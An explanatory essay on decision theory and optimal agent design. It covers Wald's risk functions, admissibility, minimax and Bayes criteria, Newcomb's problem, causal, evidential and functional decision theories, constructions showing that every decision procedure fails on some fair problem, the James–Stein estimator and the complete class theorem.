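# What optimal agent design can mean when no decision procedure is best on every problem

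## How decision procedures are compared

A decision procedure is a rule that determines what an agent does in every situation it may face. The agent may be a person, a company or a program, and the rule may be as short as "always accept the first offer" or as long as the code of an AI system. Philosophers, economists and statisticians all work on decision theory, the study of which choices are rational. One of its oldest questions is how to tell a good procedure from a bad one. Designers of AI agents face the same question, because anyone who builds an agent decides, knowingly or not, how it will choose.

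No decision procedure does best on every problem. A procedure that does well on some problems does worse than a rival on others, so ranking the two requires a further standard, and people disagree about which standard to use. Statisticians encountered this difficulty in the mid-twentieth century, and most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

### States, acts, observations and losses

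In statistics, a decision problem has four parts: several possible states of the world, one of which is the true one; the acts open to the agent; a loss for each act in each state; and an observation, made before the agent acts, whose probabilities depend on the true state.

Course notes from the University of Washington illustrate this with a student who leaves home seven minutes before class. Walking takes nine minutes, so a student who walks is always two minutes late. The bus takes 3, 6, 9 or 12 minutes depending on traffic, so a student who rides is 0, 0, 2 or 5 minutes late. The four traffic conditions are the states, bus and walk are the acts, and minutes late are the losses. Before choosing, the student glances at the street and sees either a lot of traffic or little. The glance is only a rough guide to the state, because the chance of seeing a lot of traffic is 20 per cent when the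 bus would take 3 minutes, 40 per cent when it would take 6, 60 per cent when it would take 9 and 80 per cent when it would take 12.

Two possible sights and two acts make four procedures. For each procedure and each state, one can average the loss over what the student might see. The resulting list of expected losses, one per state, is the procedure's risk function:

| Procedure | Bus takes 3 min | 6 min | 9 min | 12 min |
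|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the bus | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Always walk | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bus if traffic looks light, otherwise walk | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | 2.6 |
| Walk if traffic looks light, otherwise bus | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2 | 4.4 |

For instance, in the worst traffic the student sees the jam four times in five and walks, and otherwise boards a bus that arrives five minutes late, so the risk in the third row is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6. In general, the risk of procedure δ in state θ is R(θ, δ) = Σ P(x | θ) · L(θ, δ(x)), where the sum runs over the possible observations x and L is the loss. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) gives a more general version, which also allows a procedure to respond to an observation with a lottery over acts.

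There is no reason to use the fourth procedure, since the third is at least as good in every column. The other three are harder to rank. Taking the bus is best in light traffic and walking is best in the worst traffic. Looking first is never the only best option, but it is always close to the best. Van Rooyen (2025) makes the general point in *On Experiments* that each rule has a whole risk profile, not a single number by which to compare it with other rules.

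### The rule "always guess 5"

The same pattern appears in estimating an unknown quantity, one of the simplest tasks in statistics, so it is not just a result of how the bus example was set up.

Suppose we estimate a rod's length, θ, from 25 measurements with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, and the loss is the squared error of the estimate. Reporting the average of the measurements has a risk of 1/25, or 0.04, whatever the true length. Another procedure ignores the measurements and always guesses 5. Its risk is (θ − 5)², which is large for most values of θ but zero when θ is 5 and below 0.04 when θ is between 4.8 and 5.2. Randrianarisoa (2026), in *Elements of Decision Theory*, uses this pair of rules to show that usually no estimator is uniformly better than all the others.

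Lecture notes from Simon Fraser University give a short proof of the observation. Suppose some estimator were at least as good as every other for every possible truth. When the truth is 5, it must match the estimator that always guesses 5, which makes no error there, so it must answer 5 with certainty. When the truth is 6, it must likewise answer 6 with certainty. But the same data can occur in both cases, and one estimator cannot give both answers to the same data. The argument needs only two possible truths and data that do not settle which of them holds.

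Always guessing 5 is a silly way to measure a rod, but explaining why requires something that the state-by-state comparison leaves out, such as how likely the true length is to be near 5 or how large the error could get.

### Wald's theory

Abraham Wald made this gap the starting point of a general theory. According to MacTutor's biography *Abraham Wald*, his 1939 paper treated the two main tasks of statistics at the time, testing hypotheses and estimating quantities, as special cases of one decision problem. The paper also defined most of the concepts that follow.

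During the Second World War, according to Giocoli's *From Wald to Savage* (2011), Captain Garret Schuyler of the US Navy complained that firing trials continued for thousands of rounds after an experienced officer could have seen which method was better. In April 1943 Wald responded with a sequential test, in which the statistician decides after every observation whether to accept the hypothesis, reject it or collect more data. This made the rule for when to stop part of the decision procedure. In 1945 he recast the problem as a game in which Nature picks the state and the statistician picks the procedure. His complete class theorem of 1947 connects the procedures worth considering with those that do best on average under some weighting of the states. He brought this work together in his 1950 book, *Statistical Decision Functions*.

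Wald was cautious about which procedure to pick. As Giocoli describes it, he used probability weights over states as a mathematical tool, without assuming that such weights exist or that the statistician knows them. When they are unavailable, he suggested guarding against the worst case, because it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if Nature wanted to do harm. He defined precisely what a procedure must do to meet each standard but left the choice among standards rather open.

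### Four procedures, two problems

A small table shows that the standards can disagree. Its columns are two problems an agent might face, and its entries are payoffs (losses with the sign reversed, so higher is better). The last row is explained below.

| Procedure | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Worst payoff | Regret on 1 | Regret on 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
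| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| C | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| ¼ A + ¾ C | 8.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

One procedure dominates another if it does at least as well on every problem and better on at least one. B and C both dominate D. A procedure is admissible if no other procedure dominates it, and A, B and C are all admissible. Researchers who study AI agents call this property Pareto optimality. Admissibility is a weak requirement. Even "always guess 5" is admissible, because any rule that does as well when the truth is 5 must also always guess 5. In some unusual problems, no procedure is admissible. Duanmu and Roy give an example in which the agent may choose any loss greater than 0 and up to 1, so whatever loss it chooses, half that loss would have been better.

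Maximin picks the procedure whose row has the highest minimum payoff. Here it picks B, which guarantees 3. The late student who follows maximin always walks. Authors who state results as losses call the same criterion minimax, because it minimizes the maximum loss.

Regret is the gap between a procedure's payoff on a problem and the most that any available procedure could get there. The best payoffs are 10 on the first problem and 3 on the second, and subtracting each row from them gives the regret columns. B does poorly by this measure because its safe payoff of 3 on the first problem is 7 below the best. Minimax regret selects the procedure whose largest regret over the problem class (the set of problems under comparison) is smallest. Among the four pure procedures, that is C, whose largest regret is 2. The formula goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage's 1951 review of Wald's book.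 Savage called regret "loss" and presented minimizing its maximum as Wald's own rule, so "minimax" in older texts may refer to either criterion, and the two select different procedures on this table.

An agent can also randomize. If it follows A with probability one quarter and C with probability three quarters, its expected payoffs are 8.5 and 1.5, and its expected regret is 1.5 on both problems. The mixture beats C by the regret standard but offers a worse guarantee. Mixing can also change which procedures are admissible. The essay *Complete Class* gives an example with two possible worlds and acts worth (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1). Neither of the other acts dominates the first, but tossing a fair coin between them does, because it yields an expected 5.5 in each world.

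The remaining standard averages performance using a prior, which is a probability distribution over the states or problems, fixed before any observation. A procedure's Bayes risk is its expected loss averaged with the prior's weights. If the first problem has probability p, the average payoffs are 10p for A, 3 for B, 2 + 6p for C and 2 for D. B is best when p is below one sixth, C is best between one sixth and one half, and A is best above one half. Because the best procedure depends on the prior, anyone who uses this standard should explain where the prior came from.

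The same calculation separates the estimators. Give the rod's length a normal prior centred on 5 with standard deviation 1. "Always guess 5" then has a Bayes risk of 1 and the plain average of the measurements has 0.04. The lowest possible figure is 1/26, about 0.038, and it belongs to a rule that takes the average of the measurements and pulls it slightly towards 5. (Randrianarisoa works the example with a prior centred on zero; moving the centre changes nothing else.)

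Randrianarisoa proves that for any prior, the lowest achievable Bayes risk is at most the minimax risk, because an average cannot exceed a maximum. Applied to regret, this shows that no mixture has a smaller largest regret than the one in the last row. With equal weight on the two problems, the average regret is 1.5 for A, 3.5 for B, 1.5 for C and 4.5 for D. Any mixture of the four therefore has an average regret of at least 1.5, so its largest regret must also be at least 1.5.

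So people who agree about every number in the table can still reasonably disagree about whether A, B or C is the optimal pure procedure.

### When the columns are whole problems

In Wald's theory, a column stands for a fact the statistician does not know. Someone designing an agent can instead let each column stand for a whole decision problem, with its own acts, observations and payoffs. Savage considered a similar idea in the 1951 review. Giocoli reports that he imagined a person's entire life as one choice, the adoption of a set of maxims covering every eventuality, and admitted that this was far-fetched. It is much less far-fetched for a designer who writes a program once and then releases it. The mathematics allows this use of columns, since *Complete Class* points out that a column need only supply a preference over the acts. The paper also interprets the columns as different people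 whose interests a group must reconcile.

The student's choice of rule doesn't affect the traffic, but an agent may face problems that contain a prediction of what it will do. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960. *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophers.

A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor with an excellent record has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted the agent would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted the agent would take both.

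| | Predicted: one box | Predicted: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two well-known decision theories give different recommendations here. A decision theory is a general account of rational choice that yields a decision procedure once someone supplies beliefs and preferences. In causal decision theory, an act's value depends on what it would cause. The prediction has already been made, so the probability q that the opaque box is full is the same for either act. Taking only the opaque box is worth $1,000,000q and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so the theory recommends taking both.

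Evidential decision theory values an act by what one should expect on learning that the agent performs it. Taking one box is strong evidence that the box is full. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, calculates that if the agent is 95 per cent confident in the predictor, taking one box has an expected value of $950,000 and taking both has an expected value of $51,000. With these prizes, the evidential calculation favours one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent.

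Philosophers have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years. In a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0 per cent of professional philosophers took both boxes and 31.2 per cent took only one. Defenders of taking one box point out that the people who do so tend to become millionaires. Causal theorists reply that these people were lucky to face a full box and would have left with $1,000 more by taking both. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* notes that a causal theorist may also think it rational to cultivate, ahead of time, a disposition to take one box. This matters for agent design because a designer often chooses an agent's disposition before the predictor makes its prediction.

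Updateless decision theory moves the choice to that earlier point for every problem. The computer scientist Wei Dai proposed it in an online post in August 2009. In the notation of *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011), the agent considers every mapping f from inputs to outputs and computes EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E). The sum runs over the possible courses of events E, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f, and U(E) is the utility of E. The agent finds the mapping f* with the highest total and, on receiving input X, returns f*(X). Such a mapping, often called a policy, is a decision procedure in Wald's sense, and the agent chooses it by its average utility under a prior. Unlike in Wald's framework, the course of events can depend on the mapping. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that implements the one-box mapping usually finds the million in the box, so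 the updateless agent takes one box.

Functional decision theory gives the same advice. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) have the agent ask which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome, taking into account every place where that function is computed or modeled, including the predictor's forecast. The theory's advice differs from that of evidential decision theory when a correlation does not come from a prediction. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, while causal and functional agents smoke. Functional decision theory is incomplete, however, because it requires working out what would happen if a mathematical function returned an output that it does not in fact return. *On Functional Decision Theory*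 points out that Yudkowsky and Soares give no method for computing probabilities under such a supposition.

In a table of procedures against problems, Newcomb's problem is a single column. If the predictor is right 95 per cent of the time, a procedure that takes one box averages $950,000 and one that takes both averages $51,000. A causal theorist can accept these averages and still hold that taking both boxes is the rational act. The argument that taking both dominates taking one compares the acts for each possible content of the opaque box, and the table does not give those contents separate columns.

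Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor that rewards only agents whose rule is to pick the alphabetically first option, and punishes all others. They consider this problem unfair and Newcomb's problem fair, because Newcomb's predictor responds only to the choice it expects, while the alphabet predictor responds to how the agent chooses. Even so, the alphabetical rule does best on the alphabet problem, just as "always guess 5" does best at guessing a rod's length when the rod is 5 units long.

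## Why every decision procedure fails on some fair problem

A problem is fair if the payoff depends only on what the agent does, so that any two agents who act alike get the same payoff. Logicians call such problems extensional. One might set aside unfair problems, such as the alphabet predictor's, and look for a procedure that does best on every fair one.

No procedure does best on every fair problem either. For any procedure, someone who knows how it works can build a fair problem on which a simple rival does better. The argument has three versions, and the second and third each close a gap in the one before.

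### Meeting one's own simulation

The user drnickbone posted an early version of this argument, *Problematic Problems for TDT*, on the forum LessWrong in 2012. TDT is timeless decision theory, Eliezer Yudkowsky's forerunner of functional decision theory. Like a functional agent, a TDT agent counts a predictor's simulation of its reasoning as part of what it is deciding, so it takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

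In drnickbone's problem, Omega (the usual name for a powerful, truthful predictor) presents a visitor with two boxes. Box A holds $1,000. Omega explains that, before the visitor came in, it simulated an agent running timeless decision theory on this same problem. Omega put $1,000,000 in Box B if the simulated agent took only that box, and left Box B empty if the simulated agent took both.

An agent that follows timeless decision theory knows that the simulated agent reasoned exactly as it is reasoning now, so their choices will match. Taking both boxes would then yield $1,000 and taking only Box B would yield $1,000,000, so it takes only Box B. A causal or evidential agent can work out that the simulated agent did the same and that Box B is therefore full, so it can take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. The gap is only $1,000 here, but Omega could put almost $1,000,000 in Box A without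 changing the timeless agent's choice, and the other agents would then leave with nearly twice as much as the timeless agent.

The timeless agent would not do better by changing theories on the spot. If it responded to the problem by rewriting itself as a causal agent, the simulated agent would have done the same and taken both boxes, so the visitor would find only the $1,000.

In a cruder problem from the same post, Omega leaves Box B empty if the visitor runs timeless decision theory and fills it for anyone else, so two visitors can act identically and get different amounts. In the simulation problem, timeless decision theory is used only to determine what is in Box B, and the contents are the same for every visitor. A causal agent who took only Box B would get $1,000,000, just as the timeless agent does.

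The simulation problem does not put every theory at a disadvantage, though. If Omega simulates a causal agent instead, the simulated agent takes both boxes, because its choice can't change their contents. Box B is therefore empty, so the most any visitor can get is $1,000, and a causal visitor gets it.

The set-up is also somewhat loose. Nobody had yet fully formalized timeless decision theory, so the claim about what the simulated agent would do rested on informal reasoning. If the simulated agent faces the same problem, it too hears that an earlier simulation took place. Either what it hears is false, or there was an earlier simulation whose agent heard the same thing, and so on.

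### A problem for any theory

*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) shows how to construct a counterexample to any theory without simulation. Call the theory XDT. The agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take one but not both. If XDT permits taking the opaque box in this problem, that box is empty; otherwise, it contains $2,000. The agent knows all this.

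XDT must permit at least one of the two acts, which leaves three cases:

| XDT permits | Opaque box holds | A follower of XDT gets | A rival takes | The rival gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | Opaque box | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | Transparent box | $1,000 |
| Either box | $0 | $1,000 or $0 | Transparent box | $1,000 |

In the first two cases, the rival does the opposite of what XDT recommends and ends up $1,000 ahead. When XDT permits either box, a follower who takes the opaque box with probability p expects (1 − p) × $1,000, while a rival who always takes the transparent box gets $1,000 for certain. The two tie if p is zero, and otherwise the rival is ahead. XDT does not require p to be zero, and an agent could obey it and leave with nothing. (Skalse places the tie at p = 1, which cannot be right, because the opaque box is empty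 whenever XDT permits taking it.) So following XDT does not guarantee doing as well as everyone else.

Amending the theory to handle this problem leaves it failing on another. Suppose XDT+ agrees with XDT everywhere except in this problem, where it prescribes taking whichever box is better. Its followers now do as well as anyone on the problem built from XDT. But the same construction applied to XDT+ produces a new problem, in which the contents of the opaque box depend on what XDT+ permits, and its followers lose there for the same reason as before.

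XDT cannot avoid failure by having its followers work out what is in the opaque box. Suppose it tells them to take whichever box holds more money, given everything they know, including the rule for filling the opaque box. If XDT selects the transparent box, the opaque box holds $2,000, which is more. If XDT selects the opaque box, that box is empty. Either selection therefore violates the instruction. The rival avoids this problem because the contents do not depend on what the rival's theory recommends.

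The recipe requires little of XDT. Some theories permit no act in certain problems, such as the simplest form of ratificationism, under which an agent should perform only acts that it would still endorse after deciding on them. Skalse does not count such theories as satisfactory. Other theories give different advice to agents with different priors. For these, the rule specifies a particular prior, and the opaque box contains $2,000 only if the theory forbids agents with that prior from taking it.

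Some standard complaints about Newcomb's problem don't apply here. Newcomb's predictor must foresee what the agent will do, and one can doubt that anyone could do this reliably. Filling Skalse's opaque box only requires calculating what XDT permits, which must be possible if agents are to use XDT at all. One can even set up the boxes without knowing which theory the agent follows. A causal theorist also can't say that the richer agent was lucky to face a fuller box, since every agent who meets a given version of the problem faces the same two boxes. Skalse takes more seriously the reply that followers of XDT and followers of the rival theory face different problems because they know different things about themselves.

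### The argument in provability logic

Skalse's recipe may still look suspicious because it is circular. The contents of the opaque box depend on what XDT permits in the problem, and the problem's description includes those contents. Some circular descriptions fail to describe anything. "This sentence is false" can be neither true nor false, and a problem whose description depends on its own solution may have the same defect.

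*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) deals with a similar circle in programs that play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading each other's source code, so each program's move can depend on what the other will do. The paper uses provability logic to build programs that can cooperate with one another without having identical code and that never cooperate with an opponent who defects. Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote the paper, later used the same tools to turn drnickbone's argument into a theorem.

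Provability logic is the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not" with one extra symbol, a box. The formula □A means that A is provable in Peano Arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians also call the system GL, after Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb.

In Fallenstein's framework, an agent with m possible actions is a list of m formulas, A₁ to Aₘ, where Aᵢ means the agent takes action i. The logic must be able to prove that exactly one of these formulas is true. A universe is a similar list, U₁ to Uₙ, with one formula for each level of outcome, from best to worst. A decision problem P(a) is a universe with a gap for the agent's action, and a decision theory T(u) is an agent with a gap for the universe.

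The one restriction is that the theory may refer to the universe only inside the box symbol, so the agent can look for proofs about its universe but cannot run it as a program. Without this restriction, the agent would run the universe, which would run the agent, and neither would finish.

When theory T meets problem P, the action depends on the universe and the universe depends on the action. Writing A for the action, the circle is

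A ↔ T(P(A)),

where the double arrow means "if and only if". We need to know that this has a solution and that it has only one. The liar's formula p ↔ ¬p has no solution, and p ↔ p is true whatever p is.

A theorem that Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975 removes this worry. Suppose every occurrence of p in a formula F(p) lies inside a box. Then there is a formula B, called a fixed point, that does not contain p and satisfies B ↔ F(B). Any two fixed points are provably equivalent, so the fixed point is effectively unique. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives the example p ↔ ¬□p, in which p amounts to "p is not provable". Its fixed point, ¬□⊥, does not refer to itself. It is the statement that arithmetic does not prove a contradiction.

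The universe appears in T only inside boxes, so the agent's action appears in T(P(A)) only inside boxes too. By the theorem, each theory therefore determines exactly one action on each problem, and hence exactly one outcome. *A primer on provability logic* sets out a version of the theorem for several formulas at once, which covers agents with many actions. A computer program can find the solution.

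Fairness also needs a precise definition. Fallenstein calls a problem provably extensional if the logic proves

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

In words, if agents a and b take the same action, they get the same outcome. This condition can exclude problems that depend on whether an agent's action is provable. For example, suppose one agent always presses a button and another presses it only if arithmetic is consistent. Arithmetic is consistent, so both press. But Gödel showed that arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so there is a proof that the first agent presses and no proof that the second does. A universe that rewards an agent only when a proof of its action exists would treat the two differently, so it would not be fair. Newcomb's problem is fair under this definition if the predictor runs a copy of the agent and looks at the result. A problem is sure to be fair if the agent's action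 appears in its definition only outside provability boxes.

Fallenstein then takes any theory T and, given at least two actions and two levels of outcome, builds an "evil" problem for it. An agent facing this problem gets the best outcome if its action differs from the one T would take there, and the second-best if it matches.

To write this down, let a be the visitor's action and b a placeholder for T's action. Set F₁(a, b) = ¬(a ↔ b), which makes the best outcome occur when the actions differ. Set F₂(a, b) = (a ↔ b) for the second-best outcome, and make every worse outcome impossible. What remains is to fill the placeholder with T's actual action. The fixed-point theorem supplies a B with

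B ↔ T(F(B, B)).

The problem is then P(a) = F(a, B). Substituting B for the visitor's action a gives P(B) = F(B, B), so B ↔ T(P(B)). This equation defines T's action on P and has only one solution, so B is what T does. T therefore matches itself and gets the second-best outcome. The problem is also fair, because B is a fixed formula that doesn't depend on the visitor, and a appears only outside boxes.

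B amounts to one definite action, so a very simple rival theory gets the best outcome by ignoring the universe and always taking some other action.

Consider a theory that searches for proofs. It starts with the best outcome and looks for a proof that action 1 leads to it, then for a proof that action 2 does. If it finds neither, it repeats the search for the second-best outcome. It takes the first action for which it finds a proof. Suppose its evil problem has two actions and pays an agent $2,000 for choosing a different action from the theory's and $1,000 for choosing the same one.

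Arithmetic can prove that this agent will match itself and so will not get the $2,000. A proof that action 1 leads to $2,000 would therefore also yield a proof that the agent does not take action 1. But the agent would take action 1 if it found such a proof, so arithmetic would have proved something false. No such proof exists, and the same reasoning rules out a proof that action 2 leads to $2,000. The agent then looks for a proof that an action leads to $1,000, finds one for action 1, takes that action and receives $1,000. A rule that always takes action 2 gets $2,000.

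Giving the agent another true axiom can fix this failure, but the agent then follows a different theory, which has its own evil problem.

The theorem covers a narrower range of theories than Skalse's argument does. It applies to theories written in provability logic, which rely on facts about what is provable and don't randomize. For these theories, it shows that a problem can depend on what a theory does in that same problem and still be well defined.

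### Tossing a coin

Randomizing is the natural defence against an opponent who knows how you think, which is why people choose random combinations for safes. Whether it works here depends on what information is available to the environment.

Suppose Omega simulates an agent, the victim, choosing between two boxes, and puts $100 in the box that the simulated victim leaves behind. The victim takes the left box with probability p, and its real and simulated choices are independent. The prize is then in the left box with probability 1 − p, and the victim wins it with probability 2p(1 − p). A rival who knows p can take the box that the victim is less likely to choose, and wins with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. If p is 0.9, the victim wins 18 per cent of the time and the rival 90 per cent. If the victim tosses a fair coin, the prize is equally likely to be in either box, so everybody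 wins half the time and no rival can do better than the victim.

The defence doesn't work in Skalse's problem, where the opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it with any probability above zero. A follower who randomizes therefore gains nothing and, on average, loses part of the $1,000.

Timeless decision theory also fails on another problem from drnickbone's post. Omega presents ten boxes, one of which contains $1,000,000, and the visitor may take only one. Omega has worked out how likely an agent running timeless decision theory is to take each box, and has put the money in the least likely one. If several boxes tie, Omega uses the lowest-numbered one.

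The timeless agent's best strategy is to pick a box at random, giving each a probability of one tenth. All ten boxes then tie, so the money goes in box 1, and the agent wins the $1,000,000 10 per cent of the time, for an average of $100,000. Any other agent can work this out, take box 1 and win the full $1,000,000 every time.

The same limit holds for any victim and any number of boxes. With N boxes, the victim's probabilities of choosing each box add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/N. The prize is in the box with the smallest probability, so the victim's chance of winning is at most 1/N. With a thousand boxes, that chance is at most one in a thousand, while a rival who knows which box holds the prize wins every time. The problem is still fair, because anyone who takes the same box gets the same payoff.

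The argument depends on how Omega breaks ties and on Omega knowing the victim's probabilities exactly. If Omega broke ties at random instead of by number, the prize would be equally likely to be in any of the ten boxes, and no agent could beat the victim's 10 per cent. In the original post, Omega estimates the probabilities by running the simulation several times. But if the victim chooses evenly, small chance differences in how often it picks each box will decide where the money goes, even over a very large number of runs, and box 1 will be hardly better than the others. The argument works as intended only if Omega reads the probabilities directly from the victim's code. A victim is safe from this trap if its randomness comes from a source whose probabilities Omega cannot read.

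### How much the result rules out

All three versions support the conclusion that no decision procedure does at least as well as every rival on every fair problem. Each procedure loses on some fair problem, but other procedures may do well on that same problem. In every example above, some very simple rule gets the most that any procedure can get. Nobody has built a single fair problem on which all procedures lose.

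Procedures are not all equally good, even though each fails on some fair problem. "Always take action 2" beats the proof-searching agent on the evil problem above, but does worse on any problem where action 1 is better and the agent can prove it. One procedure can also dominate another, as B and C dominate D in the table of four procedures. No-free-lunch theorems do show that procedures perform equally well, but only on average over whole collections of problems and under assumptions that the arguments here do not make.

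Fallenstein's construction also doesn't fix how much the failing procedure loses. The procedure gets the second-best outcome instead of the best, and the difference could be a cent or a million dollars, depending on the payoffs one chooses.

The result also doesn't show that an agent is likely to meet such a problem. Each one is an environment designed around a particular procedure, and a procedure could have an evil problem and never encounter it. drnickbone ends the post by asking whether agents are more likely to face problems like these or problems like Newcomb's, on which timeless decision theory does well.

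Other agents are one possible source of such problems, and they make it harder to dismiss all of these problems as artificial. *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*, a later post about the group of theories that includes timeless and functional decision theory, uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. For the proposer, the responder's way of deciding is part of the environment. The post argues that anyone who excludes games against certain kinds of agent from the fair problems should also exclude those agents from the comparison, and that even then none of the remaining agents is rational in every permitted problem.

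## The view that any undominated procedure will do

One modest response to the impossibility results is to discard every dominated procedure and accept the rest. On this view, "optimal" can mean no more than "admissible". In the table of four procedures, A, B and C are equally good choices and only D is a mistake.

The case for discarding dominated procedures is hard to dispute, because replacing one with a procedure that dominates it cannot worsen performance and may improve it. This holds whatever the designer believes about which problems are likely, and even if the designer has no prior. Rougier (2015), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, adds that the better procedure must be known and must not take much more computation. A statistician who has learned only that some unknown rule dominates hers can reasonably keep using her own, because an undominated rule chosen at random need not dominate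 it.

People who hold this view also decline to rank the procedures that remain. To put A above B, a designer must say how likely the first problem is, or how much a bad result matters. Wald's complete class theorem supports their position by showing that, under certain conditions, every undominated procedure is the best choice for someone with the right prior. Anyone who criticises an undominated procedure is then only disagreeing with that person about which problems are likely.

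### A dominated procedure in common use

Although "always guess 5" is admissible, some methods people want to use are not. According to Efron's textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, statisticians had used one standard method for more than a century when Charles Stein shocked them in 1955 by proving it inadmissible.

Suppose a statistician must estimate ten unrelated quantities from one measurement of each, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. The loss is the sum of the ten squared errors. The usual estimator takes each measurement as the estimate. Each estimate has an expected squared error of 1, so the risk is 10 whatever the true values are. *A new perspective on dominating the James–Stein estimator* (Maruyama and Takemura, 2025) notes that the usual estimator is also minimax.

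Stein and his student Willard James published an explicit improvement in 1961. It multiplies each of the ten measurements by 1 − 8/S, where S is the sum of their squares. If S is 16, for example, each estimate is half the measurement. With n quantities, the multiplier is 1 − (n − 2)/S.

Efron's short proof that this helps begins with an identity. For normal measurements zᵢ with true means μᵢ, and any sufficiently smooth estimates mᵢ,

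E Σ(mᵢ − μᵢ)² = E Σ(zᵢ − mᵢ)² − n + 2 E Σ ∂mᵢ/∂zᵢ.

For the James–Stein estimator, the first sum on the right is (n − 2)²/S and the sum of derivatives is n − (n − 2)²/S. Putting these in gives a risk of

n − (n − 2)² E[1/S].

With three or more quantities, the subtracted term is positive for every possible set of true means, so the James–Stein estimator dominates the usual one. If all ten means are zero, the average of 1/S is 1/8 and the risk is 10 − 64/8 = 2. James and Stein's exact formula, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gives a risk of about 6.2 if every mean is 1 and about 9.3 if every mean is 3. The risk approaches 10 as the means move further from zero but always stays below it. With only one or two quantities, the usual estimator is admissible.

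The measurements can be pulled towards values other than zero, and a version for four or more quantities pulls them towards their own average. Efron uses this version to predict 18 baseball players' batting averages for the rest of the 1970 season from each player's first 45 attempts. Its total squared error was 28 per cent of the error from using the early averages unchanged.

Statisticians still mostly use the older estimator, and some of their reasons are good. In a simulation by Efron, nine of the ten true means lie between −0.81 and 1.89, and the tenth is 4. Over a thousand runs, the average total squared error was 8.13 for James–Stein and 10.12 for the older estimator, but for the tenth mean alone, the average squared error was 2.04 for James–Stein and 1.08 for the older estimator. James–Stein's dominance applies to the total error, so someone who has to answer for each estimate separately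 may not want to switch.

The James–Stein estimator's advantage also holds only for expected loss. With three quantities the multiplier is 1 − 1/S. If S is 0.01, the multiplier is −99, and the estimates fall far on the other side of zero. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) compares the two estimators' loss distributions when all three means are zero, using 100 million simulated draws. The James–Stein estimator does not stochastically dominate the usual one, because it is more likely to exceed some loss levels. A person who mainly fears very large errors could therefore keep the usual estimator.

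The James–Stein estimator is itself dominated. Replacing a negative multiplier with zero gives a better estimator, and Maruyama and Takemura prove that adding 1 to S in the denominator also gives one. James and Stein knew that their estimator was inadmissible, but thought it unlikely that any estimator treating all directions alike would be appreciably better.

Admissibility alone is a poor reason to adopt an estimator. Always guessing zero for all ten means is admissible, although its risk is 90 if every mean is 3. The useful discovery was that a particular estimator dominates the usual one.

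### The complete class theorem

Wald's theorem is simplest when there are finitely many possible worlds and finitely many procedures, and the agent may randomise among the procedures. In that case, every admissible procedure is Bayes for some prior, meaning that no other procedure has a higher average payoff under that prior. Conversely, any procedure that is Bayes for a prior that gives every world positive weight is admissible.

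Conversely, a procedure that is Bayes for a prior with positive weight on every world is undominated. A rival that dominated it would do at least as well in every world and better in at least one. Since that world has positive weight, the rival's average would be higher, and the procedure would not be Bayes.

The condition on the weights matters because a Bayes procedure can be dominated when the prior gives some world zero weight. Suppose two procedures have payoffs of (10, 1) and (10, 0) in the first and second worlds. Under a prior that puts all its weight on the first world, both average 10 and both are Bayes, but the first procedure dominates the second.

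The proof that every admissible procedure is optimal under some prior is geometric. Each procedure corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its payoffs in each world. An agent can reach any point on the line segment between two procedures' points by randomising between the procedures. The set of achievable points, V, is therefore convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

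Let r be the point of an admissible procedure, and let Q be the set of all points that dominate r, whether or not any procedure achieves them. Q is also convex, and it shares no point with V, since otherwise some procedure would dominate r.

By the separating hyperplane theorem, two convex sets that do not overlap can always be separated by a flat boundary, such as a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. Here, that means there are weights a₁, …, aₖ, not all zero, for which the sum Σaᵢxᵢ is at least as high at every point of Q as at any point of V. None of the weights is negative, because Q contains points with arbitrarily high payoffs in any one world, and a negative weight on that world would make their sums arbitrarily low. Q also contains points arbitrarily close to r, so the sum at r is at least as high as at any point of V. Dividing the weights by their total turns them into a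 prior, and r has the highest average payoff under that prior.

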